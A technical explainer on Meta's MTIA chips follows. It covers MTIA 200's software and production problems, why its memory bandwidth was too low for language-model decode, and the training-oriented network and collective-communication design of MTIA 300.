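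Programs written for GPUs do not translate directly to MTIA. In a paper also titled *Triton for MTIA*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain that GPU hardware hides delays by switching to other threads while one waits for data. On MTIA 200, the program has to overlap data transfers with arithmetic and manage the PEs' local memory, which a GPU partly handles with automatic caches.

Zhu and colleagues built a new Triton compiler that does most of this automatically. They also added commands for reductions and broadcasts between PEs, which are hard to express in standard Triton. Matrix multiplications written in Triton reached over 80% of the hardware's maximum speed, about as good as code written by hand by experts.

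They then tried 16 GPU programs, and 11 were fast enough without rewriting. Some had hidden errors because they relied on certain GPUs filling unused values with zeros, which MTIA 200 does not do. The other five needed changes, ranging from small corrections to a different approach for the most complex ones. Triton code now runs in about 60 types of production model on the chip, where it accounts for half of the layers and 47% of the running time outside matrix multiplication.

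Meta also uses AI to write such code. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes one of its systems and notes that language models have been trained on plenty of public GPU code but almost nothing about MTIA. The system therefore looks up information about the chip and gives it to the model as it works. A second system, described in *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025), relies on detailed error messages. For example, MTIA rejects a memory access that does not start at a multiple of 32 bytes, and the error message helps the model correct its code.

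The chip also had to run types of model that Meta developed after finalising the design. HSTU, the model that treats a user's history as a sequence, looks up values in tables of positions and times. MTIA 200 has no special circuit for this, so the engineers loaded the HSTU tables piece by piece into the SIMD engine's small lookup tables, which Meta had included to approximate nonlinear functions. The RISC-V vector cores handle histories of different lengths because the fixed-function units are poorly suited to them. Coburn and colleagues acknowledge that GPUs could adapt to such changes more easily.

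### Problems and improvements in production

Choosing LPDDR5 had a drawback that Meta could not measure in advance. Bits in memory occasionally flip, and error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits to detect and repair these errors. LPDDR5 has no built-in ECC, so MTIA 200's memory controller has to handle error correction, which is less efficient. Meta hoped to leave ECC off, since recommendations are only estimates and an occasional error might be acceptable.

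In a first sample of 1,700 servers, 24% had memory errors, usually on only one of their twelve boards, so about 2% of the boards were affected. Coburn and colleagues deliberately introduced errors and found that some could make a model's output meaningless. The damage depends on which bit flips. In FP16, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by less than 0.001, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into 32,768.

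Meta considered protecting only the most sensitive data, but could not find a good balance between speed and safety. Checking the data in software was too slow. Product teams could detect problems such as a sudden fall in advertising revenue, but so many errors would have overwhelmed them. Meta therefore turned ECC on, which reduced throughput by 10 to 15%. The results for the nine models already include this loss.

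Meta had designed the chip to run at 1.1 GHz, but tested about 3,000 chips at higher speeds and found almost no increase in failures at 1.35 GHz. The 23% increase in clock speed raised throughput by 5 to 20%, depending on the model. Throughput rose less than clock speed, probably because the LPDDR5 memory was no faster.

Meta also found that it had reserved too much power for each rack of three servers. It had based its first estimate on models not yet optimised for MTIA 200. After six months in production, it measured the power drawn by a server whose 24 chips were all running the most demanding models under heavy traffic, which is very unlikely in normal use. It set the new budget at the higher of this figure and the power that fully used servers drew in practice. The new budget was nearly 40% lower, so the same electricity supply could support about 1.6 times as many racks.

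In 2024, a new stress test revealed a flaw in the chip itself. About 1% of the tested servers lost contact with an MTIA chip under full load, and so did about 0.1% of production servers running certain models. The cause was a deadlock, in which several components wait for one another indefinitely:

1. The control core, which distributes work to the PEs, asked to read data from the CPU's memory.
2. The rules of the connection to the CPU made the reply wait for earlier transfers.
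3. The on-chip network was holding up those transfers until the control core finished another operation.
4. The control core could not finish, because it was waiting for the reply.

Meta fixed this with new firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. The update moved the data that the control core needed into the chip's SRAM, so the core no longer had to get it from the CPU. Meta released 23 firmware updates for MTIA 200 across its data centres in 2024, compared with one or two a year for GPUs from other companies. A normal release takes 18 days to reach every server, but an urgent one can take three hours. A company that designs its own chips can fix problems quickly, but it also has to find more of the flaws itself.

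### New features, used and unused

Meta added several features that could in theory make MTIA 200 much faster but had little effect in practice. One was support for sparsity, which lets the chip double its speed by skipping zeros when two of every four weights in a layer are zero. The highest figure in Meta's announcement, 708 TOPS in INT8, assumes this doubling. Many of Meta's recommendation models do not have enough zeros in their largest layers, and forcing more weights to zero made the predictions worse.

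INT8 was also less useful than expected. While running, the chip can find the smallest and largest values in each row of a matrix and choose a scale to fit them. Maddury and colleagues reported an accuracy of over 99.95% compared with 32-bit numbers. But converting to INT8 and back takes time, so even large layers ran only about 1.6 times as fast as in FP16, rather than twice as fast. Layers near the beginning and end of a model are especially sensitive to rounding, which limits the gain further. Most models still use FP16 without sparsity, for which the chip's peak is 177 TFLOPS, a quarter of the highest advertised figure.

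Because Meta made limited use of INT8, it has also made little use of the chip's weight compression. The chip can compress weights by up to 50% without losing information, which would reduce the demand on its memory, but FP16 weights do not compress well.

Other additions were more practical. Special instructions made embedding lookups two to three times as fast as on MTIA 100, according to Maddury and colleagues. The chip can also decompress data arriving from the CPU at up to 25 GB per second, which significantly helps retrieval models because they receive so much data this way. MTIA 200 can start a new job in less than a microsecond, up to 80% faster than before. This helps with PyTorch's eager mode, which runs each operation immediately instead of first compiling the whole model. Meta can use eager mode for complex models that cannot be fully compiled, and to update a model's weights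 while the model is in use.

It is unclear how complex a recommendation model can become before GPUs are the better choice. Coburn and colleagues write that MTIA 200 cannot handle 2 billion operations per candidate because its LPDDR5 memory is too slow, but later in the same paper they expect it to handle at least that many. The most complex of the nine models needs 1 billion. In both places, they say the limit is lower than on a GPU with HBM. The slow memory also made the chip unsuitable for large language models.

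## Why could the first two chips not serve large language models?

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory. MTIA 100 and 200 have to keep most of those weights in slow LPDDR5 memory because their SRAM is far too small. Meta found that MTIA 200 could process a user's prompt quickly enough but generated the answer too slowly.

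### Prefill and decode

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) divide the work of answering a request into two stages:

1. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. Each layer calculates two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in memory as the KV cache. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer.
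2. In decode, the model passes the newest token through all its layers. It compares that token with the stored keys to find out which earlier tokens matter, combines their values, and produces the next token. It then adds the new key and value to the cache and starts again.

Prefill and decode use the same weights. With a 1,000-token prompt, the chip uses each weight it reads during prefill for 1,000 tokens. During decode it uses each weight it reads for only one token, because the model must finish one token before starting the next. A dense model, which uses all its layers in full for every token, therefore has to read almost all its weights again each time. The main exception is the table that turns tokens into vectors, from which it reads a single row. According to *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for AI, decode reads about 100 times as many bytes per arithmetic operation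 as prefill for the language model Qwen3.

Decode also takes up most of the waiting time. In *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, Lee, Golden and colleagues (2024) ran Code Llama, Meta's language model for programming, on an Nvidia A100 GPU. One set of problems, with prompts averaging 154 tokens, needed 538 decode steps and took 4.5 seconds. Another had shorter prompts, averaging 59 tokens, but needed 1,016 steps and took 5.6 seconds.

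### Meta's tests with Llama

Coburn and colleagues tested MTIA 200 with Llama 2 7B, a small Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. The chip had to produce the first token within 600 milliseconds and each later token within 60 milliseconds. It met the first limit but missed the second. The chip did the same with the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, and the engineers traced the delay to the bandwidth of its LPDDR5 memory.

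At two bytes each, 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB. MTIA 200 reads its LPDDR5 memory at 204.8 GB per second, so reading all the parameters takes about 68 milliseconds. Even with perfect software, the chip would miss the 60-millisecond limit.

The arithmetic takes much less time. Each token needs about 14 billion operations (one multiplication and one addition per parameter), and MTIA 200 can do them in 0.08 milliseconds at its peak FP16 speed. During decode, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. At that speed, the arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 80 milliseconds, so prefill could meet its 600-millisecond limit even if the chip ran well below its peak.

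The calculation assumes a single request and no caching. Caching would make little difference, because 256 MB of SRAM holds less than 2% of the weights. A dense language model also reads every weight once per token, so unlike an embedding table, it has no frequently read rows to keep in SRAM.

The result is a minimum. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the theoretical limits of decode, also accounts for memory capacity, arithmetic speed and the time that chips spend waiting for one another. However, software can reduce the amount of data read. With 8-bit weights, the minimum for Llama 2 7B would fall to 34 milliseconds. Lee and colleagues sped up inference by 1.58 times with a method that drafts several tokens with little computation and then checks them together. Such techniques might have brought the smallest Llama models within Meta's limit, though 8-bit weights might have made the answers less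 accurate.

A single MTIA 200 cannot store the larger Llama 3 models. In a 16-bit format, Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB and Llama 3 405B takes up 810 GB. Several chips can each hold part of a model and read their parts at the same time, but each MTIA 200 can read only about 12 GB in 60 milliseconds. Reading the whole model within that limit would take at least 12 chips for the 70B model and 66 for the 405B model, or nearly three full servers for the latter.

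Those chips would also have to exchange results repeatedly for every token, and Coburn and colleagues list the lack of a fast network among the reasons MTIA 200 cannot run these models. In *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI accelerators, a Groq chip that stores models entirely in SRAM was among the best at decode when the comparison ignored communication, but not when it included it.

Adding more LPDDR5 was not practical either. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, one 16 GB LPDDR5 module supplies 51 GB per second and uses 3 watts. MTIA 200 has the bandwidth of four such modules. A single stack of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, supplies 1,638 GB per second and uses 40 watts. Matching that bandwidth would take 32 LPDDR5 modules, which would use 96 watts.

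### Batches, long conversations and experts

Real services batch requests so that each weight the chip reads serves several users. *Maia 200* (2026), a paper on Microsoft's inference chip, notes that a chip must still read each request's KV cache separately.

For every token, each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each. At two bytes per number, this KV cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, so sixteen requests with 1,000 tokens each add 8.4 GB to the 14 GB of weights. The table gives the minimum time for one decode step. The bandwidth of the two newer chips comes from Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips*. The column for one request leaves out the KV cache, which is small.

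| Chip | Memory bandwidth | One request | 16 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | 176 GB/s | 80 ms | 127 ms |
| MTIA 200 | 204.8 GB/s | 68 ms | 109 ms |
| MTIA 400 | 9.2 TB/s | 1.5 ms | 2.4 ms |
| MTIA 500 | 27.6 TB/s | 0.5 ms | 0.8 ms |

On MTIA 200, the batch produces ten times as many tokens per second in total, but each user waits 109 milliseconds for the next token, which is further over the 60-millisecond limit than without batching. With HBM, much larger batches can stay within the limit.

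Long conversations reduce the benefit of batching. Once the requests in a batch total about 27,000 tokens, the chip reads more KV cache than weights, and adding requests saves less and less. *PAT* (2025), a paper on faster decoding, notes that some newer models compress the cache or do without it. The paper's own method reads the cache only once for the parts of a prompt that several requests share.

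Mixture-of-experts models divide part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts in each such layer. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts per token, a single request reads only 3% of the expert weights in each decode step. If the model picks experts at random for each request in a batch of 32, the batch uses about 64% of the experts, and each expert in use serves only 1.6 requests on average. The model therefore reads far less data than a dense model of the same size when serving a single user, but it benefits less from batching, and memory still has to hold all the experts.

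Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, increase the number of tokens instead. Generating 10,000 tokens takes more than eleven minutes at 68 milliseconds each, compared with five seconds at MTIA 500's theoretical minimum time per token.

### Recommendation models were growing too

Meta's recommendation models were also becoming more like language models. The clearest example is HSTU. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. When a DLRM adds up the vectors of a user's past likes, it loses their order. HSTU keeps the order by arranging the history as one sequence, such as a video, a like, another video and a skip. To rank a new video, HSTU adds it to the end of the sequence and predicts what the user will do next. For retrieval, it predicts the next item that the user will respond to well.

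HSTU compares each action in a history with the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons rises with the square of the length of the history. Some histories contain up to 100,000 actions. This helps explain the 10- to 100-fold increase in computation per request that Coburn and colleagues report.

Meta had a commercial reason to accept this. Zhai and colleagues found that most DLRMs gained little from more computing power, whereas HSTU models kept improving as training computation increased a thousandfold. In tests with live users, HSTU improved Meta's main measures by 12.4%. The researchers also made inference more efficient by scoring candidates in small groups that share the computation on the user's history. This let them serve a model 285 times as complex as a DLRM within the same inference budget.

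Lee and colleagues note that, unlike a language model, HSTU does not generate its output one token at a time, so it has no decode stage. Its work is closer to prefill, and it mainly needs more arithmetic and more memory capacity. On an A100, it processed histories of about 4,800 actions in 50 milliseconds. HSTU also needs much less computation than a language model. Coburn and colleagues list 80 billion operations for one HSTU ranking request, which would be enough to process fewer than six tokens with Llama 2 7B.

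It is unclear how far MTIA 200 could follow this trend, because Coburn and colleagues contradict themselves on whether it can handle 2 billion operations per candidate. They also report that it already efficiently runs HSTU ranking models with more than 10 billion operations per sample in small batches. One possible explanation is that the number of operations is a poor guide to the load on memory. HSTU applies the same weights to thousands of past actions, so it reuses each weight many times even with one request. An ordinary ranking model has to score hundreds of candidates together to get similar reuse.

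### The case for putting inference first

Meta designed MTIA 200 before ChatGPT made language models popular. It planned MTIA 300 for recommendation too, then adapted the design for generative AI in MTIA 400 and optimised MTIA 450 and 500 for generative inference. In its roadmap, Meta calls HBM bandwidth the most important factor in the performance of such inference.

By switching to HBM, Meta gave up the cheap memory that was one source of MTIA 200's cost advantage, so it needs to save money elsewhere. Ma and Patterson report that HBM became about 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while the price of ordinary server memory had been falling.

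Meta's "inference first" argument is that GPUs designed for large-scale training are a costly choice for inference, because their arithmetic units are often idle during decode. The trend in GPU design supports this. *PAT* reports that Nvidia's GPUs went from 139 operations per byte of memory bandwidth in the V100 to 312 in the B200. Dividing Tom's Hardware's figures for 16-bit arithmetic by memory bandwidth gives about 330 for MTIA 400, 190 for MTIA 450 and 180 for MTIA 500. Even the last two have far more arithmetic than a single request needs during decode, which is about one operation per byte, because they also have to handle prefill and large batches.

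The best reply is that GPU makers can make the same change. Nvidia's new Rubin GPU has 22 TB per second of memory bandwidth, Tom's Hardware reports, compared with 18.4 for MTIA 450 and 27.6 for MTIA 500. Nvidia also sells a separate chip for decode, the Groq 3 LPU. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists its bandwidth as about 150 TB per second, though each chip holds only 0.5 GB. By selling it, Nvidia partly accepts Meta's case for specialised hardware, but also lets customers buy that hardware instead of designing their own.

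Meta's lead over what it called "existing leading commercial products" in March 2026 may therefore be short-lived. In September, Meta was still testing MTIA 450 and was about a month from finishing the design of MTIA 500, according to Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid”* (2026).

Nvidia also claims an advantage in flexibility, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that its products offer "greater performance, versatility, and fungibility than ASICs". A company can use the same GPUs for training one month and inference the next. MTIA 200 shows the risk of specialising, since it suited the work Meta had planned for but not the language models that became important during its development. Something similar could happen again. Ma and Patterson point out that diffusion models, which generate a whole image or text at once and then refine it in steps, need more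 arithmetic rather than more bandwidth.

Meta limits this risk by making MTIA 450 and 500 capable of other work, including training, and by continuing to buy GPUs. It also runs so much inference that it can probably keep specialised chips busy where a smaller company could not. Meta's roadmap contains no prices or Perf/TCO results for either chip, so it is harder to judge whether they are cheaper.

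## What changed with MTIA 300, the first MTIA chip for training?

MTIA 300 is the first MTIA chip Meta designed to train recommendation models. Training spreads one model over dozens or hundreds of chips that constantly exchange data, so Meta put the network connections inside the chip's package and added separate circuits to handle the data exchange. According to Meta's figures, the chip communicates several times faster than GPUs but is about as fast overall.

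MTIA 300 was in production by March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*. It was probably the chip Reuters reported on in March 2025, when two sources said Meta was testing its first in-house training chip. Interaksyon's *Meta begins testing its first in-house AI training chip* (2025), which carries the Reuters text, describes a small deployment that Meta planned to expand. TSMC made the chip, according to South China Morning Post's *Meta tests first in-house AI training chip, produced by TSMC*. TrendForce adds that Meta wanted to use its own training chips by 2026, first for recommendations and later for generative AI.

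That chip was almost certainly MTIA 300, which matches its purpose and schedule and which Krishnamurthy and Bland call Meta's first training chip. The only plausible alternative is an earlier training chip that Meta dropped without announcing it.

### Why training depends on communication

Training repeats the same step many times. The model makes predictions for a batch of past examples, compares them with what users did, and calculates gradients, which show how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Each chip processes a different part of the batch to save time.

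The dense layers of a recommendation model are small enough for every chip to keep a full copy. The embedding tables are too big for that, so engineers split them between the chips. Each chip then holds only some of the tables but needs vectors from all of them. One training step runs as follows:

1. Each chip looks up vectors in its own tables for the whole batch and sends them to the chips that need them. This exchange is an AllToAll, in which every chip sends different data to every other chip.
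2. Each chip runs the dense layers on its own examples and calculates gradients.
3. A second AllToAll returns the gradients for the embedding vectors to the chips that hold the tables.
4. An AllReduce adds up the dense layers' gradients from all the chips and gives each chip the total, so that the copies stay identical.
5. The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into new parameter values, updates the model. Some optimisers divide this work between the chips, which then use an AllGather to give each other their results.

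AllToAll, AllReduce and AllGather are collective operations, in which many chips exchange data. *A Distributed Data-Parallel PyTorch Implementation of the Distributed Shampoo Optimizer* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an optimiser that needs an AllGather in every step.

The chips exchange a lot of data. If each chip processes 1,000 examples, and each example needs 500 vectors of 128 two-byte numbers, then each chip needs 128 MB of vectors before it can finish its dense layers. Nearly all of this comes from other chips, and each chip has to send back a similar amount of gradients afterwards.

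*HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026), a paper on MTIA 300's communication software, describes the collectives recorded in two real training jobs, one on 40 chips and one on 256. Both jobs mainly used medium-sized and large collectives. The paper also reports that AllToAll takes up most of the communication time in Meta's recommendation models generally.

### A ring AllReduce with four chips

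An AllReduce combines data as well as moving it. Suppose chips A, B, C and D each have gradients for the same dense layers, and each needs the sum. If B, C and D sent everything to A, A would have to receive three full sets of gradients and then send out three copies of the result. The other chips' connections would be idle much of the time.

A ring spreads the load evenly. Each chip divides its gradients into four parts and sends one part to its neighbour in each step. The table shows which part travels over each connection:

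| Step | A to B | B to C | C to D | D to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
| 2 | Part 4 | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
| 3 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 1 | Part 2 |
| 4 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 1 |
| 5 | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
| 6 | Part 4 | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |

Suppose one number in part 1 is 2 on A, 5 on B, 1 on C and 4 on D. In step 1, A sends its 2 to B, which adds 5 to make 7. In step 2, B sends the 7 to C, which adds 1 to make 8. In step 3, C sends the 8 to D, which adds 4 to make 12, the complete sum. The remaining steps only copy the 12 from D to A, then from A to B, and then from B to C.

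The other parts go round in the same way from different starting points. After step 3, each chip has the complete sum for one part. Engineers call this first half a ReduceScatter and the second half an AllGather.

Each chip sends six quarters of its gradients, or 1.5 times their full size. With n chips, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its gradients, so the traffic per chip stays below twice that size however large the ring is. A larger ring needs more steps (30 for 16 chips), and each step adds a short delay. Rings therefore suit large amounts of data better than small ones.

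### A bigger chip with faster memory

MTIA 200 could not do this work well, since it had slow memory and no fast network of its own. MTIA 300 differs from it in almost every respect:

| | MTIA 200 | MTIA 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies, apart from memory | One | One compute, two network |
| Manufacturing process | 5 nm | 3 nm (compute), 5 nm (network) |
| Grid of PEs | 8 by 8 | 12 by 6, plus a spare row |
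| Main memory | 64–128 GB of LPDDR5 | 216 GB of HBM3E |
| Memory bandwidth | 204.8 GB/s | 6.1 TB/s |
| 8-bit format | INT8 | FP8 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 354 trillion | About 1,200 trillion |
| Thermal design power | 85 W | 800 W |
| Accelerators per CPU | 12 | 1 |

The peak speed of MTIA 300 is calculated from the increases Meta states for the later chips in its roadmap and the 12 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second that ServeTheHome reports for MTIA 400.

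From MTIA 200 to MTIA 300, memory bandwidth rose about 30-fold, while peak 8-bit speed rose about 3.4-fold. MTIA 300 can do about 200 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read a byte from its main memory, down from about 1,700 on MTIA 200, so its arithmetic units spend less time waiting for data.

Training needs this bandwidth because it uses memory more heavily than inference does. A chip has to keep each layer's activations until it has calculated the gradients, and it has to update the embedding tables as well as read them. Keeping most of the working data in SRAM, as Meta did with MTIA 200, would be hard during training. Krishnamurthy and Bland point out that the larger memory also reduces communication. Each chip can process a larger part of the batch, so Meta needs fewer chips for the same job.

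The change in number format also suits training. Gradients vary widely in size, but the largest value in INT8 is only 127 times its smallest positive value, so small gradients become zero. In a common version of FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, the ratio is about 230,000. Krishnamurthy and Bland write that the fast network also lets them exchange data in formats more precise than 8-bit ones.

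MTIA 300 is made up of chiplets, small dies made separately and joined in one package. The compute chiplet has 72 working PEs, only eight more than MTIA 200. If a manufacturing fault disables one, a PE from a spare row can replace it, so Meta can use chips it would otherwise have to discard. Both RISC-V cores in each PE now have vector instructions, whereas only one did before.

MTIA 300 uses more than nine times as much power as MTIA 200 and needs liquid cooling. Despite a newer manufacturing process, its peak arithmetic speed per watt is lower, presumably because much of the power goes to the HBM and the network. It also relies more on CPUs. Meta pairs each chip with its own CPU, which can do some of the optimiser's calculations.

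### Twelve network interfaces in the package

A network interface card (NIC) connects a computer to a network. In most GPU servers, NICs are separate cards that receive data over PCIe, the standard connection between the parts of a server. MTIA 200 worked in a similar way. When presenting that chip in 2024, Meta described a NIC only as an option for connecting chips in different racks.

MTIA 300 has six NICs on each of its two network chiplets. Each NIC can carry 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s, so the twelve can carry 1.2 TB/s, nearly 40 times the speed of the link between MTIA 200 and its CPU. The NICs use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which copies data from one chip's memory into another's without using the processors at either end.

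Krishnamurthy and Bland overstate the difference when they say this removes a bottleneck in traditional GPU systems, where the CPU has to mediate between the GPU and the network. Programs running on Nvidia's GPUs can already give instructions directly to the NIC, as Bland and colleagues note in their own paper.

The chips use two networks. Sixteen MTIA 300s in a rack form a scale-up domain, the group of accelerators joined by the fastest links. Slower scale-out links connect the racks. Both networks use the same type of NIC, so Meta can move bandwidth from one to the other by changing the wiring, without redesigning the chip.

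Meta's publications divide the twelve NICs differently. Bland and colleagues describe an initial configuration with eight NICs for scale-up (800 GB/s), two for scale-out (200 GB/s) and two in reserve. Krishnamurthy and Bland report up to 1 TB/s for scale-up within a rack and the same 200 GB/s for scale-out between racks.

Two things could explain the extra 200 GB/s. Meta may have counted the reserve NICs as part of the scale-up network, which would bring the total to the advertised 1.2 TB/s. Or chips in the same rack may also use their scale-out NICs to reach each other. Something like this must have happened in the tests by Bland and colleagues, who measured 940 GB/s within a rack, more than eight NICs can carry. Under either explanation, a chip can use at most 1 TB/s within its rack and 200 GB/s beyond it.

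Meta also shortened the procedure for starting a transfer. Normally, software writes a request into a queue in memory, then alerts the NIC by writing to an address called a doorbell. The NIC has to read the request from memory before it can fetch the data and send it. With MTIA 300's express doorbells, software writes the request directly to the doorbell address, so the NIC doesn't have to read it from memory. This saves about 800 nanoseconds per operation.

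The saving is most useful for small messages. A NIC takes about 40 nanoseconds to transmit 4 KB, but a millisecond to transmit 100 MB. A ring of 16 chips could save up to 24 microseconds over its 30 steps, which is noticeable only if the AllReduce is short. The drawback is that the NIC has to store all pending requests in its small memory, which limits how many connections it can have open. Bland and colleagues reuse idle connections and have not reached the limit in practice.

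### Separate engines for communication

A GPU usually runs collectives on its streaming multiprocessors, the same compute blocks that train the model. While some of them handle communication, they are not available for arithmetic. MTIA 300 has 16 message engines for this purpose, separate from the grid of PEs. Each one contains:

- a small RISC-V core, which works through the list of transfers and additions;
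- an interface that passes each request to the right NIC;
- a near-memory compute unit, which copies data and adds it up.

The near-memory compute units do the additions in a ring AllReduce. In the first half of this operation, each chip adds its own gradients to everything it receives. The message engines are at the edge of the chip, next to the HBM and the cache, and can add the numbers there, so the PEs don't have to interrupt their training work.

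Together, the 16 units can process 2.8 TB/s, more than twice the total bandwidth of the NICs, so the additions do not slow the network. The units accept two 16-bit formats and one 32-bit format. They always add in 32 bits, which reduces the rounding error in each addition, and convert the result back if necessary. They can only add and copy, so any more complicated calculation still needs the PEs.

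Communication and training still share the chip's memory. Meta divides the cache into partitions to limit interference, so that temporary network data does not push out data needed to train the model.

### Planning a whole exchange in advance

The message engines need instructions, and these come from the Hoot Collective Communications Library (HCCL), which Meta developed together with the chip. When a PyTorch program requests a collective, HCCL runs on the CPU and writes out the entire operation before it starts. The instructions tell the engines to transfer data, to add or copy it, or to wait for or set a value in memory. They also specify which instructions have to finish before others can begin. For chip B in the four-chip ring, the list would start like this:

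1. Receive part 1 from A.
2. When it has arrived, add B's own part 1 to it.
3. When the sum is ready, send it to C.

The CPU copies the list into the chip's HBM and takes no further part in the operation. A control core on the chip waits for any earlier work the collective depends on to finish, then starts the message engines. HCCL usually divides a large collective into several lists so that several engines can work at once. For example, an AllReduce can run as several rings, each with a share of the data.

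A chip may send data before its neighbour is ready to receive it. The receiving NIC then rejects the message, and the sender waits longer before each retry. To avoid this, HCCL can make the sender wait for a signal from the receiver. Signalling also takes time, so HCCL can limit the signal to the first transfer and have the receiver prepare in advance for enough later ones.

Writing the list also takes time, but during training the CPU can do it while the chip is busy with earlier work. Bland and colleagues found that this did not delay their training jobs. HCCL can also save a finished list, and reusing it takes less than 10 microseconds.

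These delays are harder to hide in inference, where messages are often small and a user is waiting. Copying instructions to the chip took about 17 microseconds in a test, and the control core needed about 3 more to pass them on. Meta therefore wrote versions of AllToAll and AllReduce that run on the PEs and use the express doorbells directly. Within a rack, these versions finish in less than 6 microseconds, but they occupy the compute grid again.

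In mixture-of-experts models, the amount of data for each chip depends on which experts the model picks. HCCL can prepare the collective before the amounts are known, fill them in later, and start it when the PEs set a value in memory. In one example, the collective appeared to run for 123 microseconds but held up the computation for only 31. Meta needs these methods mainly for the later MTIA chips, which reuse MTIA 300's communication hardware for generative AI.

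### Communication speed within and between racks

Bland and colleagues measured up to 940 GB/s per chip for collectives within one rack, or 94% of the theoretical maximum. They ran each collective 1,000 times in a row after 100 warm-up runs, and left out the time for copying and scheduling instructions, since training would normally hide it. The figure is therefore a best case for large exchanges.

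Each chip has only 200 GB/s of bandwidth between racks, but some collectives can largely avoid this limit. An AllGather on 128 chips, which fill eight racks, still reached 838 GB/s. HCCL minimizes traffic between racks and lets chips in the same rack pass data on to each other. In the ideal case, each chip receives 7 of the 127 pieces it needs from other racks and the remaining 120 from chips in its own rack.

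AllToAll cannot use this shortcut, because every chip needs different data. On 32 chips, about half of the data has to leave the rack, which limits each chip to about 390 GB/s. On 128 chips, 88% has to leave, and the limit falls to about 230 GB/s. AllToAll takes up more time than any other collective in recommendation training, but it benefits least from the fast links within each rack once a job needs several racks.

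Bland and colleagues tested whether communication slows arithmetic by running a large matrix multiplication on the PEs of 16 chips while the message engines carried out 100 collectives in a row. The multiplication slowed by about 0.5%, probably because the NICs were also using the HBM.

Krishnamurthy and Bland contrast this with a loss of over 20% on GPUs. InfoQ's *Meta Expands Its Custom Silicon Strategy From Compute Into Networking* (2026) presents the 20% as a measurement on the GPU Meta used for comparison. Meta's engineers write only that GPUs "can see" such a loss, and do not name the GPU or describe the test. Bland and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, reduces the problem by using only a few of the GPU's compute blocks. The 20% is therefore better read as a bad case than a typical one.

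### Comparison with GPUs on real models

Meta's main result comes from a production recommendation model with 150 billion parameters. On 40 accelerators, MTIA 300's total communication time was 3.9 times shorter than that of an "equivalent GPU cluster", according to Krishnamurthy and Bland.

The faster network could explain nearly all of this. Suppose the cluster used Nvidia's H100 GPUs in servers of eight, with the usual 50 GB/s network connection per GPU. In an AllToAll on 40 GPUs, each one would send 82% of its data to other servers. Forty MTIA 300s would fill two racks and half of a third. The eight chips in the half-full rack would also send 82% of their data to other racks, but at 200 GB/s. These chips would finish last, so the whole AllToAll would be four times as fast as on the GPUs. This estimate is rough, because Meta has not described the cluster and the model also uses other collectives,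 but it suggests that bandwidth matters more to the result than the message engines do.

Faster communication speeds up training only until computation becomes the slower part. In a post on training GEM, its large advertising model, Meta (2026) explains that the slowest accelerator determines how long a step takes, and that accelerator's time depends on whichever takes longer, computation or communication. If a step needs 50 milliseconds of computation and 100 of communication, and the two overlap completely, it takes 100 milliseconds. Making communication 3.9 times faster reduces it to 26 milliseconds, but the step still takes 50, so training is only twice as fast. If computation had already been the slower part, training would not speed up.

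This helps explain why Meta claims only rough parity overall. According to ServeTheHome, Meta said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that MTIA 300 matched GPUs at a "competitive TCO". That is much weaker than the 44% saving it reported for MTIA 200. The GPUs were probably H100s, which Meta used for its other published comparisons with MTIA 300. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. MTIA 300 peaks at about 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and chips usually run about half as fast in 16 bits. Meta's chip therefore seems to make up for slower arithmetic with faster memory and communication.

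ServeTheHome also mentions a speedup of more than 1.8 times in both the forward pass, which computes the predictions, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients. This would contradict parity if it applied to whole training steps. It more likely applies to operations limited by memory, such as embedding lookups. MTIA 300's memory bandwidth is about 1.8 times the 3.35 TB/s of a standard H100, and ServeTheHome attributes the speedup partly to memory and cache bandwidth.

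Bland and colleagues report that the H100 also tends to be faster at sending small messages between accelerators, while MTIA 300 has a clear advantage with 16 or more accelerators or with messages over 16 MB. They attribute this advantage to MTIA 300's larger scale-up domain and 2.2 times higher scale-up bandwidth. Recommendation training mostly uses larger messages, so slower small messages matter less there than they would in inference. The H100 is a generation older than the B200, which has more memory bandwidth than MTIA 300, so parity with the H100 does not mean parity with the best GPUs available when MTIA 300 entered production.

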